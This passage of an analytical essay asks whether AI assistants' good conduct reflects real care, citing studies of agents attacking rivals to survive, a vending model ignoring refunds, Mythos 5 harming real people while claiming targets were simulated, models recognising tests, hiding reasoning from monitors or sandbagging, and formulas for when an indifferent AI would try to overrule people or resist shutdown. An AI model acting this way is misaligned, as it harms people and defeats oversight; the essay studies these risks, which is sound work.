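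So some models had little to give up by behaving well, and calling their conduct a failure to make a sacrifice would be an overstatement. They misbehaved because they had the opportunity, perhaps because it made the work easier or the scenario seemed to invite it.

Helping another agent to survive is a more direct sacrifice. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes trials in which two AI agents were running out of energy, and each could share its supply or attack the other to take more. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 50%. Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, but it shared in only 16.7% of trials and mostly did neither. These percentages look like fractions of six trials, which would be far too few for a firm conclusion. The potential victim was also another program rather than a person.

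In a test closer to Ben's trade, Andon Labs had models run competing vending machines for a simulated year and told each to make more money than the others. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 finished with a record average balance of $11,182 and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Ben would have paid at least some of those refunds, because his customers talk to each other. Whether Opus 5 would treat real customers the same way depends partly on whether it believed these ones were real.

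A model's own account of its values is a poor substitute for any of these tests. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) gave 24 models forced choices between their own interest and someone else's, and asked them how altruistic they were. The models' descriptions of their altruism didn't match their choices.

### When a low rate of harm isn't restraint

A model can stay out of trouble by refusing to cause harm or by never noticing that it could. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, separate these. In their scenarios, a model must either do a particular harm or lose a particular goal. They write the rate of harm that safety tests usually report as a product:

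P(harm) = P(the model decides) × P(harm | the model decides).

Suppose a model does harm in 5 runs out of 100. It may have faced the choice every time and refused 95 times, or it may have reached the choice only ten times and done harm in half of them. The model looks fairly safe in the first case, but in the second it would become dangerous if it were more attentive and so reached the choice more often.

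Jaipersaud and Creager tested one older model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. It did harm less often when it had to work out the conflict from a simulated mailbox than when the prompt stated the conflict directly. In most of the harmless runs, it never reached a decision. More capable models are likely to notice more, so they might do harm more often.

*AM-Bench* allows a rough check on this. Its judge recorded whether a model's reasoning identified the threat, the opening and the wrongness of using it, and gave a reason for the choice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did all of that in 99.8% of runs, so its near-perfect conduct was not due to failing to notice the threat or the opening. Gemini 3 Flash did so in only 30%, though it misbehaved in 54.6% of runs when both threat and opening were present. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues attribute the newer Claude's record to better safety training, citing the work on teaching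 Claude ethical reasons.

When a model does decide, it may weigh the two sides much as a person would. Jaipersaud and Creager first asked Qwen which of two goals would be worse to lose, and which of two harms would be more severe. From many such comparisons they calculated a score for the importance of each goal, *G*, and the severity of each harm, *H*. Then they tested whether those scores predicted its choices in new conflicts through a simple sum:

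log-odds of choosing harm ≈ *α* + *β*₁*G* − *β*₂*H*.

Here *α* is the model's general leaning, and the two *β*s are the weights it gives to goals and harms. The sum accounted for more than half the variation in conflicts the researchers had held back. A more important goal made harm more likely by about the same factor, whatever the harm was.

This resembles the rule for when people help, with the severity of the harm in place of the benefit *b* and the importance of the goal in place of the cost *c*. But *β*₂ ÷ *β*₁ isn't necessarily Qwen's welfare trade-off ratio, because an approval-seeking character would also avoid severe harms more than mild ones, since people condemn them more strongly. The weights show how a model trades the severity of a harm against the importance of a goal, but don't explain why the harm matters to it.

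### If the model suspects a test

Everything at stake in these experiments is made up, except whatever value a model puts on the task itself. No pig dies, and no company is really about to shut the model down. A model that realizes this may behave differently from one that doesn't, and current models often consider whether a scenario is staged.

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, on its tests of models before release. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of runs of one test. The model could have considered this without believing it, as a careful agent in a strange situation might, but even a moderate suspicion of being tested can change what its choices reveal.

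Let *q* be the chance, in the model's estimate, that it is in a test. Suppose that it pays the price *c* of sparing someone either way, for instance in points on its task. The other person gains *b* only if the situation is real, and the model gains approval worth *r* only if it is a test. Sparing them is then worthwhile when *w*(1 − *q*)*b* + *qr* > *c*, which means that

*w* > (*c* − *qr*) ÷ ((1 − *q*)*b*).

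The table takes *c* as 1 and *b* as 4, which are invented numbers.

| Model's estimate of the chance of a test | Lowest *w* that leads to sparing, if approval is worth nothing | Lowest *w* that leads to sparing, if approval is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| 75% | 1.00 | −1.25 |

Suspecting a test can therefore make an assistant either more or less likely to spare others. If an assistant like Ana, with a ratio of 0.3 and no interest in approval, puts the chance of a test at 50%, it will press on with its task because the people in its way may well be imaginary. An assistant like Ben, which cares only about approval, will spare them. If both put the chance at 0%, the one like Ana will spare the people and the one like Ben will press on. A test that both half suspect would wrongly rank the one like Ben as more caring.

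Experiments have found changes in behaviour in both directions. When Brazilek and colleagues told Sonnet 5 that its shift on the farm was an evaluation, the share of animals it drove over fell from 19% to 10%, while Haiku 4.5's barely changed. When they said that the treatment of animals would count towards the score, the share fell below 1% for both models. The scoring criteria evidently mattered much more than the knowledge of being evaluated. In their reasoning, models also drew opposite conclusions from the belief that the animals weren't real. DeepSeek argued that driving over an animal was acceptable in a game, while Gemini decided to respect the animals anyway.

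GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of the energy trials by default, but in only 16.7% when the instructions called the situation a game. Qwen also leaned further towards refusing to do harm when Jaipersaud and Creager set their test conflicts in a fictional story.

In an exercise in the summer of 2026, AISI asked an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network, with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Leaving them alone would have meant giving up one way of completing its task, so the model faced an unstaged conflict between its assigned goal and other people's welfare.

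In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation to find out what had happened. The model often used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also often went ahead in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar problems to a lesser degree.

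The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that telling Mythos 5 a target was a real person with no connection to the exercise didn't reduce how often it acted. The model also never wrongly argued that the targets were real, whereas someone who honestly couldn't tell would make mistakes in both directions. Its estimate of *q* seems to have risen when a high estimate was convenient, so its stated belief that nobody was real is a weak excuse.

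For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model suspected a simulation. Good behaviour under suspicion deserves less trust, because a model that seeks approval has a strong reason to behave well when it thinks it is being tested. This makes it hard to interpret why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the repeated tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause is improved training or a stronger suspicion of being in a test.

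Investigators at Anthropic examined its models' internal activity during behavioural audits for signs that the models suspected they were being tested but didn't say so. An AI judge rated whether a belief in being tested had shaped something the model did. The judge found such a link in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic did not estimate how much the belief changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

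Even the 43% could be too low. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers realise. Reading a model's written reasoning may not show whether it has recognised a test. 凤凰网 notes that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in one run that evaluators were reading its reasoning, and that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less when they knew a monitor was watching.

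Researchers could learn more by repeating one choice in which a model must give something up to help or spare others, while making the test easier or harder to recognise. Brazilek and colleagues did this on a small scale with their briefings. If a model kept giving up as much for someone else's sake however recognisable the test was, the wish to impress graders would be a poor explanation. The result would still apply only to modest stakes, since no one can safely offer a model a real chance to gain a great deal by harming people.

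## Why would the difference matter for AI systems more powerful than today's?

A far more capable AI than today's might find chances to profit from harming people without anyone offering them.

An assistant that drafts emails has little to gain by deceiving its user. The user would probably notice, and the developer would retrain the assistant. A system that ran a company's computers, wrote its software and advised its directors could gain more. Money, computing power and protection from being switched off would probably help it get whatever it wanted, and it might be able to secure them without anyone noticing. Its interests could conflict with the company's every day, while Ben's conflict with a reader's only occasionally, such as when the reader is about to buy a boiler they don't need.

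A small change to the rule for when people help brings in the chance of success. Suppose a system could try to overrule people. If it succeeds, it gains *g* and they lose *b*. If it fails, it loses *k*, because its developer retrains it or shuts it down. Let *s* be its chance of success and *w*, as before, its welfare trade-off ratio. It leaves people alone when

*w* > (*s* × *g* − (1 − *s*) × *k*) ÷ (*s* × *b*).

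The table takes *g* and *k* as 10 and *b* as 20, which are invented numbers.

| Chance of success | Lowest *w* that keeps the system from trying |
|---|---|
| 10% | −4 |
| 25% | −1 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.38 |
| 99% | 0.49 |

An indifferent system, with a ratio of 0, behaves well while its chance of success is below one half and misbehaves once the chance is higher, though its motives stay the same. At a 10% chance of success, even a system that hated people would leave them alone, so its good conduct would rule out almost no motives.

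Power also makes helping easier. A system that could design a drug in an afternoon would need to care only a little about the patients to do it. So a powerful system that cared only slightly about people might do them a lot of good and still refuse to let them switch it off.

Carlsmith's essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* lists two more things that affect such a choice. One is how satisfied the AI is with its best harmless option. The more satisfied it is, the smaller *g* is. The other is how averse the AI is to the harmful act itself. The formula doesn't include this aversion, which could stop even an AI that cared about nobody from choosing the act.

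### Getting it right the first time

To find out whether an AI would refuse a real chance to take control, somebody has to give it one. If the AI takes the chance, people may not be able to try again. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". An AI has to learn good conduct where it can't do much damage, then behave well on the first try in situations where it can.

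Safe tests also become rarer as AIs improve. Carlsmith points out that a system skilled enough at manipulation might be dangerous even to talk to, and one skilled enough at hacking might be dangerous to run on most computers.

Some kinds of conduct carry over easily to new situations. Carlsmith imagines an AI that could do most tasks better by pressing a button for extra computing power. Its developers have trained it not to press the button, but they have never tried it with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. They can predict what it would do by leaving fans of several other teams out of the training and then testing the AI with those fans. If it doesn't press the button, it probably won't with Dolphins fans either, unless it is deliberately misleading its developers.

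A change in the chance of success is harder to prepare for, because that change is what would make an indifferent AI act differently. With the numbers in the table, such an AI would pass tests at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and testers could not predict from those results what it would do at 60%.

Developers could try to convince an AI that it had a real chance to take control when it didn't. Carlsmith thinks this would help enormously if it worked, but a clever AI might recognise the trick and wait for a real opportunity. Researchers may one day be able to create the false belief by altering the AI's internal state, like inducing a hallucination, though he doesn't think anyone should count on it.

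### A friend who never had the chance

Carlsmith argues that trust doesn't always need a direct test. For example, he is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, though Bob has never had one.

That confidence comes partly from knowing what people in general are like. Carlsmith notes that people understand human psychology through introspection and historical experience as well as by watching behaviour. Many people, such as a nephew who measures out a rich aunt's medicine, could have killed someone who trusted them and profited from it, but very few have done so. So Bob is probably safe even before anyone considers his record.

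Bob's past behavior matters too. A close friend has usually seen him tired, short of money and in the wrong, and knows what he did when kindness brought him nothing. These situations are small but revealing, and they come from many parts of his life.

Forum answers contain very few of them. Suppose one person in 100,000 (an invented figure) would kill a stranger for money if they were sure to get away with it. Such people can explain a filling valve as well as anyone, so the chance that whoever wrote the boiler answer is one of them is still about one in 100,000. A reader who would feel safe alone with Ana is relying on what people are generally like, and her answer adds almost no evidence.

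But Ben, who wouldn't spend four minutes on a stranger without the hope of votes, would almost certainly also refuse to kill one for money. People's reasons for helping can be quite separate from their reasons for not doing harm. If an assistant really resembled an ordinary forum writer, even Ben, people might be able to trust it with their lives, at least while its powers were ordinary.

Carlsmith imagines giving someone who seems extremely nice, and isn't deceiving you, the chance to kill you and steal your money. He thinks their choice would be much harder to predict if you first gave them a drug that greatly increased their intelligence. He therefore advises developers to increase an AI's abilities only while it has no dangerous options, and to test it thoroughly again before it gets any.

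### Does an actress become the people she studies?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, don't think an assistant resembles the people in its training text. In an online supplement, *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, they compare a language model to an excellent actress who learns to predict each drunk in a bar. She doesn't get drunk herself. If she did, her predictions would get worse, because she might confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol.

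People often predict someone's anger by imagining being angry themselves, which works because human brains are built alike. A language model has no such shortcut, so Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason for it to predict kind people by becoming kind. They write that if a company trained an AI only on humanity's kindest words, its kindness "wouldn't be real".

Unlike the cheap-help argument, this objection applies even to help that was hard to give. If it is right, a model trained on text from a million people who made real sacrifices, like Ana, would be no more likely to care than one trained on text from a million people like Ben.

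In Zack Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir, argue about the analogy. Simplicia's first example is clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. A small network that learns to predict the answers really learns to do the sums, by placing the numbers around a circle. Doomimir replies that knowing how to do arithmetic is all there is to it, but being nice takes more than knowing how nice people behave. Simplicia answers that, for safety, it doesn't matter whether an actress playing a drunk is really drunk, as long as she stays in character.

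Simplicia then asks what testable predictions the analogy makes. Doomimir compares the AI to a con man who borrows $5 and pays it back so the lender will trust him with more. Like Ben's answer about the boiler, the repayment is a small favour with a private reward, and an honest borrower would also have repaid the $5.

The con man has a plan, but it is unclear whether a network trained to predict text has one. Simplicia objects that a language model is only a model of people, not an agent that uses such a model to get what it wants. Doomimir thinks this is true only for now, because powerful problem-solving requires searching for ways to reach goals.

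Simplicia also argues that better training cases can fix many failures. In one video game, the coin was always at the right-hand edge during training, so an AI that seemed to have learned to collect it had really learned to go right. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to correct this. Baines and colleagues' ship dispatcher also changed its priorities after conflicting cases replaced 2% of its examples. Doomimir makes the good point that somebody has to think of moving the coin beforehand, and that with a very powerful AI they might discover the oversight too late.

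Another of Simplicia's examples helps her case less. Networks can learn to read handwritten digits even when there are twenty wrong labels for every right one, as long as the right label is still more common than any single wrong one. A few mistaken ratings might therefore not matter much. But if raters consistently prefer flattery to a frank answer, they reward the wrong reply most, and collecting more ratings doesn't help.

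The Anthropic researchers who proposed the persona selection model think the Assistant's traits explain much of what it does. They point out that assistants often seem frustrated when they struggle with a task, although nobody explicitly trained them to, but a good actress playing the Assistant would seem frustrated too, whether or not she was. Better evidence comes from experiments in which training models on sabotaged code made them malicious in other conversations, because a change of character explains why the malice spread.

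Yudkowsky and Soares discuss those experiments in a second supplement, *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, and consider them minor good news because developers may be able to make fairly weak AIs behave well in many ways at once. But Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a model's idea of goodness is accurate enough for a superintelligence to pursue, and they think what matters is the machinery that chooses which "mask" the AI wears.

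The analogy with an actress gives a reason to doubt that predicting kindness makes a network kind, but a weaker reason to expect betrayal. An actress drops her role because she has a life outside the theatre, and it is disputed whether a network has anything comparable.

### Would a caring character last?

Even if the character does explain everything an assistant does, it might not last through a large increase in ability. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona selection model as roughly true but argues that it fails for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. No superintelligence wrote any of the training text, and human authors had to invent the thoughts of those that appear in novels. Developers would have to reach that level through a huge amount of reinforcement learning, and the AI would have to extrapolate how its character would behave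 with that much ability.

The essay describes a robot making coffee when a baby gets in its way. If the robot's character is kind, it is unlikely to think of kicking the baby aside, and it would reject the idea if it did. Both depend on the character already knowing what a baby is and why kicking one is bad. A superintelligence would have to make choices about things for which people don't yet have concepts. People would face such choices too if they became much more intelligent, but they would hope to become so by learning and reflecting, whereas the AI would do it by solving enormous numbers of mathematics and programming problems for reward.

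One reader commented that people who enhanced their own intelligence would have a similar problem, because they would have no examples of kind superhumans to follow either. Another expects the motives that developers reinforce in post-training to mostly persist, but worries mainly about a character that only ever signalled virtue and stops when it finds itself powerful. Ben would be like this if the only thing that changed was what he could get away with.

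If motives persist as AI systems grow more powerful, finding out whether today's assistant is more like Ana or Ben would be very useful for predicting its successors. But if motives change along the way, even proof that today's assistant cares wouldn't be enough to show that its successors will.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Steven Byrnes argues that an AI has only two practical ways to achieve impressive things. It can imitate skilled people, or it can search for actions that bring about what it wants. He argues that imitation doesn't make an AI ruthless by default, because most people aren't ruthless, but that search does, because it will use any method that works. Byrnes expects search to turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying", which would turn a helper that cares into one that only appears to.

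Byrnes thinks that imitation alone can't take an AI far beyond human knowledge. In the comments, he imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, then opening it to see whether they have invented new sciences. To do that, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and Byrnes thinks that choice would have to depend on which ideas get results. Over the centuries, the influence of the original human text would fade.

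A reader objected that human inventors also pursue results, but their social instincts usually stop them from being ruthless. A model might pick up something similar from text and keep it while it learned. Byrnes agrees that evolution made people less ruthless and hopes programmers will find a way to do the same for AI, but he thinks nobody knows how yet. His argument is a good reason to doubt that concern learned from text would survive heavy training for results, if nothing else protected it. He also thinks superintelligence will probably come from a different kind of AI, in which case the motives of people on forums would hardly matter.

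### Could reliable refusal be enough?

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, written when he was about to start a job at Anthropic, Carlsmith replies that an AI may not need human-like care to be safe. He wants to build an AI that follows instructions and reliably rejects options such as resisting shutdown or seizing power, rather than one that people could trust to rule the world. It would judge an action partly by its results and partly by what kind of act it is, such as whether it involves lying. He thinks absolute bans would be a mistake because an AI probably should lie sometimes when the stakes are high enough, so its aversion to lying would need a limited weight.

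Such an AI could have strange motives. Suppose it is committed to "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout its training but differs in some unusual cases. It could still be safe if the two agreed in the dangerous situations it met. Carlsmith compares this to software that recognises cats in photographs, which can make mistakes no person would make and still be reliable on most new pictures. An AI that tried to create the most cat-like image possible would need a much more accurate idea of a cat. For the same reason, he thinks refusing to do harm requires less precision than making the world as good as possible.

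Carlsmith describes several ways this could fail. An AI that wouldn't lie might find a way to take over without lying. Its aversion to breaking rules could be too weak to outweigh a large gain, or so strong that the AI would be useless, because almost any action carries some risk of breaking one. An AI could also be *scheming*, which means behaving well in tests so that people will give it more power. He calls relying on AIs with alien motives "extremely scary".

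Let *r* be an AI's aversion to the harmful act itself. An AI that cares about nobody will refrain when

*r* > *s* × *g* − (1 − *s*) × *k*.

With the earlier numbers, an AI with a 99% chance of success refrains only if *r* is above 9.8. At 10%, *r* only has to be above −8, so even an AI that rather liked causing harm would refrain. Refusals when there is little to gain are therefore weak evidence of a strong aversion, just as easy help is weak evidence of concern.

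Help text can teach a model some of what people regard as harm, because forum users sometimes refuse a request, such as one for help reading a partner's private messages. But refusing takes no effort and usually wins approval, so it doesn't show what the writer would still refuse to do for a large reward. Most answers don't involve a refusal. A model can also learn to help without learning to refuse, as helpful-only models do, which comply with any request.

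If Carlsmith is right, developers might not need to know whether an assistant is more like Ana or Ben. They could train it to refuse harmful options and test this directly in a wide range of safe cases. The tests would have to include cases where the instructions don't mention ethics. In HarvestBench, several models that spared nearly every animal when morality counted towards their score drove over most of them when it didn't.

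### When low risk depends on limited ability

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. The report also considered it very unlikely that the models had severe misalignment (aims in conflict with their developers') in nearly all situations without anyone noticing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then reviewed that part of the report.

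In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from the models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's account, so the review isn't an independent test of the models. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions.

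A model with limited capability belongs near the top of the table, where an attempt to overrule people would probably fail. Even an indifferent model would behave well there for that reason, so a thousand well-behaved runs aren't strong evidence that a model cares. They support the narrower conclusion that this model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe with its present abilities and oversight. Harmful conduct in the same conditions would be more informative, since it would suggest that the model either put little weight on the harm or badly misjudged its chances of success.

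Even the narrower conclusion depends on measuring a model's abilities correctly. Kumari reports Anthropic's warning that a model could "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test, to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. Such a model would seem safe because the test understated its abilities.

The limits may not last long either. Anthropic's report acknowledges that abilities and behavioural tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Models past that threshold could speed up the development of more capable successors, and a lack of ability could no longer explain those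 successors' good conduct.
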